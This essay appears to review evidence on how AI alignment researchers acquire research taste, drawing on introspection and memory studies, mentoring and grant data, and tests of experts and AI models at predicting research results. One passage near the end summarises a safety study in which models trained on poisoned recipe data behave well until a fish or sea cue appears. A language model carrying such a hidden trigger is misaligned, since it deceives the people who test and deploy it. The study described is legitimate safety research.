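More recent evidence is more favorable to self-reports. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes or movies that differed on nine attributes. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for movies. Decision scientists had predicted only 0.44 for homes.

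People also knew how much weight they had given each attribute better than observers who had seen all their choices and were paid a bonus for accuracy. They were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% identified the right method, compared with about 17% for random guessing.

This is encouraging for researchers' descriptions of how they work now. For example, Perez's weights for judging collaborators could be roughly right, and he could check them against the people he chose. But the participants knew from the start to pay attention to how they chose, and they reported straight afterwards. Also, a researcher who knows they prefer cheap experiments doesn't necessarily know who or what taught them this preference.

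*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends introspection with a similar distinction. It re-examines an experiment in which Nisbett and Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned its position. According to the article, people who cite this experiment against introspection confuse the process of deciding with its causes. Even if this is right, the defense doesn't extend to accounts of learning, because a statement like "My mentor gave me taste" is a claim about a cause.

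### Remembering a worse past

To know that something improved their taste, researchers have to remember what their taste was like before. In 1984 the psychologists Michael Conway and Michael Ross reported an experiment on students who had signed up for a study-skills course. Some took the course while others stayed on a waiting list. Everyone rated their own skills at the start and later tried to recall those ratings. The course didn't improve grades, but the students who took it remembered their initial ratings as lower than they had been. Those on the waiting list made no such systematic error.

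A student could therefore rate their skills at 5 out of 10, take a useless course, still be at 5, and honestly report an improvement because they misremember starting at 3. The same could happen to someone who has spent six months in a mentoring programme, particularly if they gave up a job for it. Olah thinks his taste has improved, and Perez remembers being bad at some of his own criteria early on. Both are probably right, but ratings they made at the time would be much better evidence.

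People can also forget that they changed their minds. Nisbett and Wilson describe a study of high-school students whose opinions on busing (transporting pupils to integrate schools racially) were already on file. In group discussions, a student secretly working for the experimenters argued against whatever the group believed. Most of the students who had supported busing ended up opposing it. The experimenters then asked the students to recall their original opinions and warned that they would check the answers. On average, the former supporters remembered having opposed busing all along.

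Turner may have done something similar. When Pope's approach made the older ones look worse to Turner, he concluded that he had always thought alignment was doomed but hadn't admitted it to himself. The busing study suggests a simpler explanation, that he changed his mind in 2022 and mistook the new opinion for an old one. A written estimate of his from 2021 could settle the question.

### What experts leave out

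Researchers leave some of what they know out of their accounts because they have stopped noticing it. Ericsson and Simon describe a 1966 memory experiment in which people learned lists of paired syllables. Someone who already knows that A goes with B and B goes with C can use B to learn that A goes with C. Most people said they had used links like this. A group that kept practising for ten extra rounds reported them much less often, which suggests they had started going straight from A to C. Chess grandmasters also tend to leave out the observations that lead them directly to a good move.

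Writing the knowledge down early doesn't entirely solve the problem. In another experiment that Ericsson and Simon discuss, people learned to tell which items fitted a hidden rule, wrote down their version of the rule and sorted a set of items. A week later they sorted the items again using only what they had written. Their new answers were closer to those of strangers working from the same notes than to their own earlier answers. The differences were small, but people had evidently known something they hadn't written down. The gap was widest for notes written midway through learning, when people were probably considering complicated rules that were hard to express. Researchers who reread their advice years later could also miss part of what they meant.

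In *Taste = saying things that are obvious*, David Africa (2026) says that Geoffrey Irving, who helped to propose debate as an oversight method, may have the best taste of anyone he talks to fairly regularly. Irving has repeatedly told Africa that his own suggestions aren't special and that he just says what seems obvious.

Africa gives examples of good suggestions from Irving. For a project on whether AI models can detect that someone is testing them, Irving suggested replaying data from real use, which could be done with few resources. Africa and a colleague first tried comparing pairs of transcripts, and found after a few months that replaying the data worked really well. On another project, Irving wanted them to start by systematically searching the possible designs for a document used in training. They instead chose one approach early and got good results, which they now find hard to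 interpret. Africa thinks the search would have left them less confused.

Africa doesn't list any suggestions that failed, so his note doesn't show how often Irving is right. But it helps explain why Irving might be a poor source on his own taste. If his best suggestions seem obvious to him, he has little reason to explain them or ask himself where he learned to make them. People who write advice essays probably say too much about skills they still find difficult and too little about those they use without noticing. Africa thinks saying the obvious is hard because it requires working through a problem and clearing away mistaken assumptions. He has decided to write down more of what seems obvious to him.

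### Who is left to ask

Perfect memories wouldn't remove the survivorship bias that Olah pointed out to Szegedy, which affects the choice of people to interview as well as the ideas they remember. Suppose that half of 1,000 beginners defy their mentors. Of these, 4% become prominent and another 20% do solid work. Of the rest, 2% become prominent and 60% do solid work. These percentages are invented, and they give the following numbers:

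| | Prominent | Solid work | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 who defied their mentors | 20 | 100 | 380 |
| 500 who followed them | 10 | 300 | 190 |

An interviewer who speaks only to the 30 prominent researchers will find that two thirds of them defied their mentors, and those who did may well credit their success to it. But 76% of all those who defied their mentors neither became prominent nor did solid work, compared with 38% of those who followed their mentors. If the interviewer also spoke to everyone who did solid work, only 28% of the people interviewed would have defied a mentor.

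Defiance could still benefit the field. In this example it produces 10 more prominent researchers and 200 fewer solid ones, which is a net gain if one prominent researcher contributes more than 20 solid ones do. Some people would say that is true of research. A beginner who mainly wants a good chance of doing useful work would still do better to follow their mentor. The calculation holds only if defiance caused the difference, but unusually able or stubborn people might be more likely both to defy their mentors and to become prominent.

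A few accounts come from people whose plans didn't work out, such as the engineer who left interpretability for model testing, but even that engineer stayed in the field. Someone who gave up on alignment and went back to a software job has little reason to write about research taste, and few people would think to interview them.

### Turner in 2019, 2022 and 2024

Turner has described his research at several points in his career, so readers can see how his account changed. *How I do research*, posted by December 2019, recommended staring at a problem alone and ignoring earlier work as much as possible. He had almost instantly concluded that "responsibility for outcomes" had no simple core, without reading what philosophers had written about it, and he called this the right move. He told readers to forget about whether they had the background to solve a problem. He wrote that when he was starting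 out, he had been too fascinated to remember that he wasn't allowed to solve it.

In *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, by contrast, he remembers the same period for his insecurity and his deference to other people.

The comments on the 2019 post help to reconcile these accounts. After some readers objected to Turner's typography, one of them sharply, he replied that he had already found the site's comments intimidating and wouldn't have kept posting after a thread like that in 2017, so he didn't invent the anxiety in hindsight. He may have been nervous about readers even while he was bold about research problems, and had no reason to mention the nervousness in a post of advice.

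The 2022 essay lists six main mistakes, and Turner says he figured out four of them that spring. That could be accurate, because Pope's new approach and Yudkowsky's fiction had both given him a lot to think about that year. But recent insights are also the easiest to remember. He also says he started taking serious notes when he reached a passage in Yudkowsky's story, which might have made that spring's insights easier to date than earlier ones.

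Turner himself warns against living by narratives. In 2018 he saw himself as an upstart alignment researcher. Then he hurt his hands and couldn't type, and he felt that nothing would go as it should because his life no longer fit that story. His account of a spring in which everything became clear is also a good story, and he may have made it neater than what happened.

By the end of 2022 he had moved from theory to experiments. In October 2024 he said he had done so because AI was moving quickly and he wanted to have a concrete effect, because he was tired of arguing with people online, and because the researcher Andrew Critch had persuaded him that such arguments weren't very productive. He still thought the theory he had developed with Pope was broadly correct, but wished he had stated its claims in a way that was easier to criticise.

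His view of his papers on power-seeking had changed too. In 2022 he said he had stayed with the topic because it was comfortable, and regretted it. In 2024 he was still proud of the 281 theorems in his thesis, but said that the papers wrongly treated the reward used to train an AI system as the system's goal. He sometimes imagined retracting one of them. He had also added a notice to the copy of the 2019 post on his website, explaining that as of 2024 it no longer accurately represented how he did research, and that he didn't necessarily endorse or renounce its examples.

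In 2019 Turner credited independent thinking, and in 2022 he credited overcoming his fear of criticism. By 2024 he was attributing his change of direction to the state of AI and a colleague's advice. These explanations are compatible, but each fits what he was doing when he wrote it. A reader who saw only one would get a much simpler idea of how he learned.

### What the accounts are good for

Turner's 2022 essay also recommends marking each thing people say as an observation or an inference, a habit that helps in reading accounts like his. For example, it is an observation that Chan spent a month on tree-shaped networks, but an inference that a few toy tasks would have shown him the problem much sooner. Researchers are usually good witnesses to what they tried, how long it took and whom they talked to. They may be the only witnesses to abandoned projects, since nobody published a paper about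 them.

The inferences are still useful as hypotheses. Garriga-Alonso may be wrong about why he spent years on Bayesian machine learning, but others can test his rule of avoiding heavily mathematical work by checking how such work turned out in several fields.

People rarely invent failures that make them look bad, so such admissions deserve extra weight, though somewhat less on a site where readers admire people for admitting mistakes. In the comments, Yudkowsky congratulated Turner on his progress, and the site selected Turner's essay for its podcast. Admitting a mistake that has already been fixed also makes the author look wiser now, as in the study-skills experiment. The most convincing admissions are about problems that remain, such as Turner's remark that he wasn't sure he had fixed the general error behind his false hopes.

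Predictions written down in advance are better evidence still. In January 2023, Turner found that he could steer a maze-solving network by changing its internal activity. He had seen this work on only a few mazes, but he immediately wrote down a 60% chance that the technique would be a big deal for language models. Dozens of papers on it followed. One success at 60% isn't strong evidence of good taste, especially since Turner chose which prediction to recall, but at least he didn't have to rely on memory for the number.

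### Three weeks of Kwa's journal

Kwa kept a more detailed record after leaving MIRI. *Thomas Kwa's research journal* covers 12 November to 5 December 2023, with entries every few days. He wanted feedback from readers and hoped other junior researchers could avoid repeating his mistakes.

In one project, Kwa studied how KataGo, a program that plays Go, plans its moves. He tried to make it choose the worst move available, and the early results looked promising. He suspected it was doing something trivial, and when he looked at its moves on 13 November, he found it was just playing in one of two corners. Getting that far had taken about 14 days of work, and he wished he had checked earlier.

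Kwa also worked on finding circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. On 25 November he argued that better methods for finding them would have several uses, including removing unwanted abilities from a model. Three days later someone from an online chat group pointed him to a paper that already did more than half of what he had hoped for. The same day he talked to Shlegeris and concluded that anyone who wants to remove abilities should perhaps aim for that directly. He realised he would have to choose between the two goals.

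He then spent much of a week confused by a simple test case. The known circuit had 11 connections, but his method found a two-connection circuit that worked almost perfectly. He suspected a bug and wrote more and more tests before discovering that the smaller circuit was correct.

Kwa's journal is messier and more informative than a retrospective essay, in which he might have turned all this into a lesson about checking for trivial solutions. It shows that he was right to suspect a trivial result from KataGo, but wrong to suspect his own code when the second one appeared. It also records small influences, such as the person who sent him the paper, that he could easily have forgotten a few years later.

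The entries include some predictions that readers can check. He expected the basic code for his circuit method to take two days, and it did. On 27 November he thought he could get the remaining test cases running the next day, but just over a week later he was still investigating the simplest one. Checking these forecasts shows how well he plans his time, but it gives little evidence of whether he chose good problems.

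Three weeks is too short to show whether his taste improved, and he knew that other people would read what he wrote. The journal also lacks the forecasts that would be most useful for judging his choice of problems. On 20 November he described a table that would list research directions with estimates of how likely each was to succeed, how likely it was to matter for future AI systems and how much good it would do if so. He thought he first needed an updated list of what everyone was working on, and the journal doesn't include a completed table.

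## What studies of mentoring, failure and prediction show

A journal like Kwa's, however full, describes only one researcher. Other studies have followed thousands of scientists through their careers or compared experts' predictions with actual results, so they depend much less on memory. But few of them concern alignment, and most measure prizes, citations or agreement between experts rather than research taste itself.

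### Nobel laureates as apprentices

The best-known evidence about mentors is partly self-report. The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman interviewed 41 Nobel laureates working in the United States. Her book *Scientific Elite* (1977) reports that 48 of the 92 American laureates she studied had worked as students or assistants under someone who also won the prize. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), Robert Merton draws on the interviews and reports that laureates highly valued finding basic problems. They typically said they developed their sense of which problems mattered during their training. Merton thinks creative surroundings also gave them some of the confidence to look for risky but important problems.

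This fits what Olah and Nanda say about mentors. But the laureates were recalling their training long afterwards, and Zuckerman had no comparable interviews with talented apprentices who never won anything.

According to *Identification of successful mentoring communities using network-based analysis of mentor–mentee relationships*, Zuckerman found that most laureates were quite selective about their mentors and generally chose them before either person had won. Bukodi, Goldthorpe and Steinberg, in *Social stratification in science*, describe her account as one in which masters and apprentices select each other. Mutual selection among able people could produce a figure like 48 out of 92 even if the mentors taught their apprentices nothing.

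### Separating teaching from selection

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, tried to get around this problem using records of 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics who published between 1960 and 2017. They matched mentors who later won a scientific prize with mentors who never did, using 11 attributes that a student could have seen, such as citations, publications and number of students. They matched them on these attributes for each year until the prize. A student choosing by reputation would have had no reason to prefer the future winner, so both kinds of mentor should have attracted equally able students.

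Students who graduated before their mentor won a prize were 5.2 times as likely to win prizes themselves as students whose mentors did not win one. The gap was just as large for students who had graduated at least ten years before their mentor's prize. After Ma and colleagues adjusted for factors such as the students' own citations and co-authors, students of future winners still had about 2.1 times the odds of winning a prize and about 1.4 times the odds of election to the National Academy of Sciences.

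The students who did best worked on different topics from their mentors and wrote few of their papers with them. This suggests they learned something more general than a topic. Ma and colleagues, following Zuckerman, suggest it was tacit knowledge, which can include how to select problems. But they didn't measure taste, and a student who already had good taste would also be more likely to leave the mentor's topic.

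Zuckerman's interviews reveal a weakness in the matching. If future laureates could spot an exceptional mentor before the prize committees did, they were using information that isn't in a publication record, and the two groups of students weren't equal. The groups did get similar first jobs, and a sample of them had similar IQs. But for about ten years after graduation, the future winners' students had weaker records, with 28 citations a year against 37 for the other group. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that their test is conservative. It could also mean that these students were already more willing to work on slow, risky problems when they chose their mentors.

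Either way, a trainee's first few papers may be a poor measure of what a mentor taught them. Students also did worse when their mentor had more students, which gives some support to choosing a mentor with time to spare.

Most mentors aren't future prizewinners, and the average effect of having a mentor is small. *Promoting professional identity, motivation, and persistence* cites an analysis of 166 studies in which the correlation between having a mentor and academic success was 0.19. That would account for about 4% of the differences in academic success between students.

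Which mentors a student has may matter more than whether they have one. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) found that postdoctoral mentors contributed more than PhD supervisors to the success of 18,856 biomedical researchers. *A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) followed more than 95,000 scientists, mostly mathematicians, and found that having several supervisors was better than having one. Supervisors with very different expertise made both success and failure more likely. But the 2020 study measured success by how many PhD students a scientist later supervised, which has little to do with choosing good problems.

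### A grant narrowly missed

The evidence on failure is stronger because luck decided who failed. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) studied junior scientists who applied to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1990 and 2005 for a grant worth about $1.3 million over five years. The NIH mostly funds proposals whose review scores pass a threshold; 561 applicants narrowly won a grant and 623 narrowly missed one. The two groups looked the same beforehand on all 11 characteristics that Wang and colleagues compared.

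Among people who kept applying for NIH grants, those who had narrowly missed one published about as many papers as the winners. Over the next five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% for the winners. But a near miss also raised the chance of disappearing from the NIH system for good by about 12.6 percentage points.

The departure of weaker scientists after rejection can't fully explain why the near-missers did better. Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by removing winners from the comparison until the same share of each group remained. They removed the winners with the fewest highly cited papers and the most papers overall, as if everyone whom rejection drove out would have been among the least successful. The near-missers still did better than the remaining winners.

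For science as a whole, the gains and losses may roughly cancel out. Suppose that 80 out of 100 winners and 68 out of 100 near-missers stay, and that each person who stays publishes 20 papers. These numbers are invented, apart from the gap of 12. The winners would then produce about 213 highly cited papers and the near-missers about 219.

The near-missers probably didn't learn that their ideas were bad, because the NIH funded proposals with almost the same scores. They may have worked harder, or improved their plans while revising them. Wang and colleagues also checked whether the near-missers had changed their research direction, institution or collaborators, but found only a slight shift towards fashionable topics, which didn't explain the gap. So failure seems more likely to help by motivating people than by getting them out of a bad field, though Wang and colleagues think it may teach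 lessons too.

A rejected grant is in some ways more like a low score from a mentor than a failed experiment, because it reflects what other people think of an untested idea. A trainee shouldn't read much into a score just below the mentor's usual standard, and mentors should remember that a similarly narrow rejection drove away about one scientist in eight. The study can't show what happens after a much lower score, and it measures success mainly by citations, which partly reflect popularity.

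### What training programmes can count

Wiblin's count of Nanda's successful trainees is some evidence about careers but very little about taste, partly because a programme such as MATS may also help people by introducing them to employers.

Older programmes have the same difficulty. *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* evaluates an NIH fellowship by whether people later applied for or won NIH research grants. This is a reasonable measure for a funder that wants more independent scientists, but someone can win grants for years to work on unimportant problems. The evaluation at least follows applicants as well as award winners. An alignment programme could also follow people it narrowly accepted and narrowly rejected, and have strangers judge the problems both groups chose a few years later.

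Baig and colleagues came closer to measuring judgement. Their ten raters came from MATS and Constellation, an AI safety research centre, and had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. Before any discussion, two raters agreed on which proposal was better barely more often than chance. Experience in these places evidently doesn't give people a shared sense of what a good proposal looks like. The study had no beginners for comparison, so experience might still have improved the raters' judgement.

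### Picking the better of two ideas

Raters can agree and still be wrong, so it is useful to test experts on questions with known answers. Wen and colleagues recruited 25 experts to predict which of two ideas had done better on a set of benchmarks. Five experts judged each pair, spending about nine minutes on it, and their majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs.

With so few pairs, the experts might have been unlucky. A panel whose true accuracy was 60% would do this badly about 9% of the time. But other figures from the study are also discouraging. The best expert on each topic was right 60% of the time, while the luckiest of five people tossing coins for nine pairs would average 69%. The experts agreed with their own majority 75% of the time, not far above the 69% expected from five people tossing coins.

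Assuming that a mentor is right 60% of the time may therefore be optimistic, at least for quick judgements like these. The pairs were deliberately difficult, though, and a mentor who knows a project well can spend much longer on it. The experts were also often misled when the worse idea was the more mathematical one, much as Garriga-Alonso says he was by Bayesian machine learning.

The outcomes were partly predictable. Wen and colleagues trained the AI model GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs of ideas with their results, and gave it a tool for finding related papers. It then picked the better idea in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs, up from about 52% without the training. On the experts' 45 pairs, it was right 64% of the time. Training the model to write out its reasoning before answering didn't help, perhaps because the reasoning it first learned from was poor.

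*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained on past outcomes can match or beat leading models at forecasting research success. It covers only language research and doesn't show that such models help anyone choose projects.

People could practice the same way. At nine minutes a pair, 6,000 pairs would take about 900 hours, or less than six months of full-time work. Nobody knows whether a person would learn as much from the pairs as GPT-4.1 did. The older model GPT-3.5 improved only from 45% to 54% after the same training, so a learner may need to know the field well first. Still, a mentor could collect a few hundred old results for trainees to predict, which would give them feedback from real outcomes as well as the mentor's opinions.

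### How much confidence to put in a score

It also helps to ask how sure the mentor is. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) found that both experts and AI models were more often right when they were confident. Baig and colleagues could check only whether other researchers agreed, but confidence mattered there too. The table shows how often two researchers preferred the same proposal, depending on how confident one of them was:

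| Confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Talking in pairs didn't raise agreement overall. It seems to have helped only when a researcher still felt strongly afterwards, and that result comes from just 65 comparisons. When that researcher had also scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale, agreement rose to 83%, based on 19 comparisons.

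A trainee could therefore ignore most small differences in a mentor's scores. A large difference that the mentor still defends after an argument deserves much more attention, though it may only reflect what other researchers in the mentor's circle believe.

### The same ideas before and after

Mentors usually rate an idea before anyone has tried it. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested how well such ratings hold up. They randomly assigned ideas to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying them out and wrote short papers about the results. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas and an AI model the other 24. Other experts then scored the finished projects from 1 to 10 without knowing who had thought of them:

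| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI ideas, effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Human ideas, effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| AI ideas, overall | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Human ideas, overall | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Reviewers rated the AI ideas higher than the human ones before anyone had tried them. Afterward the AI ideas scored slightly lower, but with so few ideas the difference could be chance. Si and colleagues found that reviewers of the finished projects considered more factors and noticed weaknesses that earlier reviewers had missed.

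The human ideas kept the same average score for effectiveness, but reviewers could still have misjudged individual ones. In most cases, an idea's score beforehand was only weakly correlated with its score afterwards. Among the AI ideas, those rated more exciting beforehand tended to be rated less exciting afterwards.

Some of this is noise, because reviewers disagree about finished papers too. If half the variation in each set of scores were noise, even a perfect relationship between the underlying qualities would produce a correlation of only 0.5. The later scores are also opinions, and a three-month project can't show whether an idea matters in the long run.

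Even so, the study shows that when a mentor rates a list of ideas, the trainee may learn to write ideas that merely sound good. A simple remedy is for the mentor to rate the same ideas again once somebody has tried them, which would also give the mentor feedback.

### Tests of taste in AI models

Researchers have also begun to test whether AI models have research taste. Their work matters for human trainees because the researchers have to define taste precisely enough to score it, and the models' mistakes are easy to examine.

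In August 2026, Baig and colleagues reported that the best model they tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers' preferences on 60% of 92 pairs of safety proposals. After keeping only pairs with a clear and confident preference, they estimated that other researchers would agree on 77%. Examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. Models often used the examples to work out which techniques particular researchers liked. A trainee with a list of a mentor's scores could easily do the same, and would get better at predicting the scores without understanding the reasons for them.

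In *TastyBench*, Mahajan, Yilin and yix (2025) ranked 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models by how quickly they gathered citations, rather than by people's opinions, and asked models to compare the ideas behind them. The leading models of the time did poorly. Mahajan and colleagues point out that citations may reflect an author's fame or computing budget, that all the papers described ideas that had worked, and that no humans took the test. The result therefore shows little about whether models have worse taste than people, since a mentor with excellent taste could also score badly.

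*Can Frontier Models Autocomplete Safety Research* (2026) describes a test of smaller decisions about which follow-up experiments to run. Seven AI models were given the main finding of a safety paper and proposed up to 64 follow-up experiments each time. A separate run of an AI model judged whether any proposals matched the paper's own experiments, which the seven models had not been shown. Together, their proposals matched all eight experiments from one paper but only two of seven from another.

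In the harder paper, researchers had trained models on harmless recipes mixed with recipes for poisonous fish. The models seemed well behaved until a question mentioned fish or the sea. The test models suggested varying the mixture, as the researchers had done, but did not suggest examining inoculation prompting, which means asking a model to behave badly during training so that it learns not to elsewhere. The researchers had found that this protection could fail when a question contained the right cue.

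Some of the models' other suggestions were sensible, such as making the fish recipes safe and the others poisonous. These received no credit because the published paper was treated as the answer. A commenter who was building a similar test said models were hard to grade on another paper, about emotion concepts, because its researchers could justifiably have gone in many directions. A trainee who predicts a different next experiment from the mentor's may also have found a good alternative.

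### When intuition becomes skill

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about expert intuition. Kahneman studied its errors, and Klein studied people such as firefighters who make good decisions quickly. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that people can develop skilled intuition under two conditions. Their surroundings must be regular enough for the cues they notice to predict what will happen, and they must get enough practice and feedback to learn those cues. Firefighters often meet both conditions, but stock pickers generally don't. People can feel confident even when neither condition holds, so confidence isn't enough to show that their intuition is skilled.

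Research decisions differ a lot by this standard:

| Decision | Do the cues predict the outcome? | Is there enough feedback? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which experiment to run next | often | yes, if experiments take hours |
| Which of two methods will score higher | partly, since a trained model was right 77% of the time | rarely, without practice on old results |
| Which problem will matter for future AI | unknown | no |

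Problem selection in alignment does badly on both counts. The cues may stop working as AI changes. For example, people had sensible reasons for choosing sparse autoencoders, but a lesson learned from one generation of models may not apply to the next. The trained model's success shows that there are patterns to which methods score well on benchmarks, but a method can score well and do nothing to make advanced AI safer.

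Feedback is even scarcer. Suppose that projects with a certain feature, such as a simple method, succeed 60% of the time and others 50%. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need to see about 775 projects to have a good chance of detecting the difference, which would take more than 250 years at three projects a year. If the rates were 80% and 50%, about 77 projects would be enough, or 26 years. People can act sensibly on weaker evidence and learn from colleagues' projects, but someone a few years into the field has little evidence to go on. These figures also assume that the researcher finds out whether each project succeeded in the sense that matters.

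Mentors face the same limits, so their advice deserves more trust on experiments than on research agendas. Their ratings of a whole agenda's importance are more speculative.

Researchers could partly avoid this problem if the judgement they develop on quick decisions carried over to slow ones, as Nanda believes it does. In the comments on *TASTE: Can AI Models Judge AI Safety Research Proposals?*, one of its creators distinguishes taste in research with easily verified results from taste in research with results that are hard to verify, and thinks it is unclear whether training a model to do well on one hard-to-verify test would help it with others. Mahajan and colleagues also list as an open question how choosing problems well relates to designing experiments well. None of these studies measured both skills in the same people.
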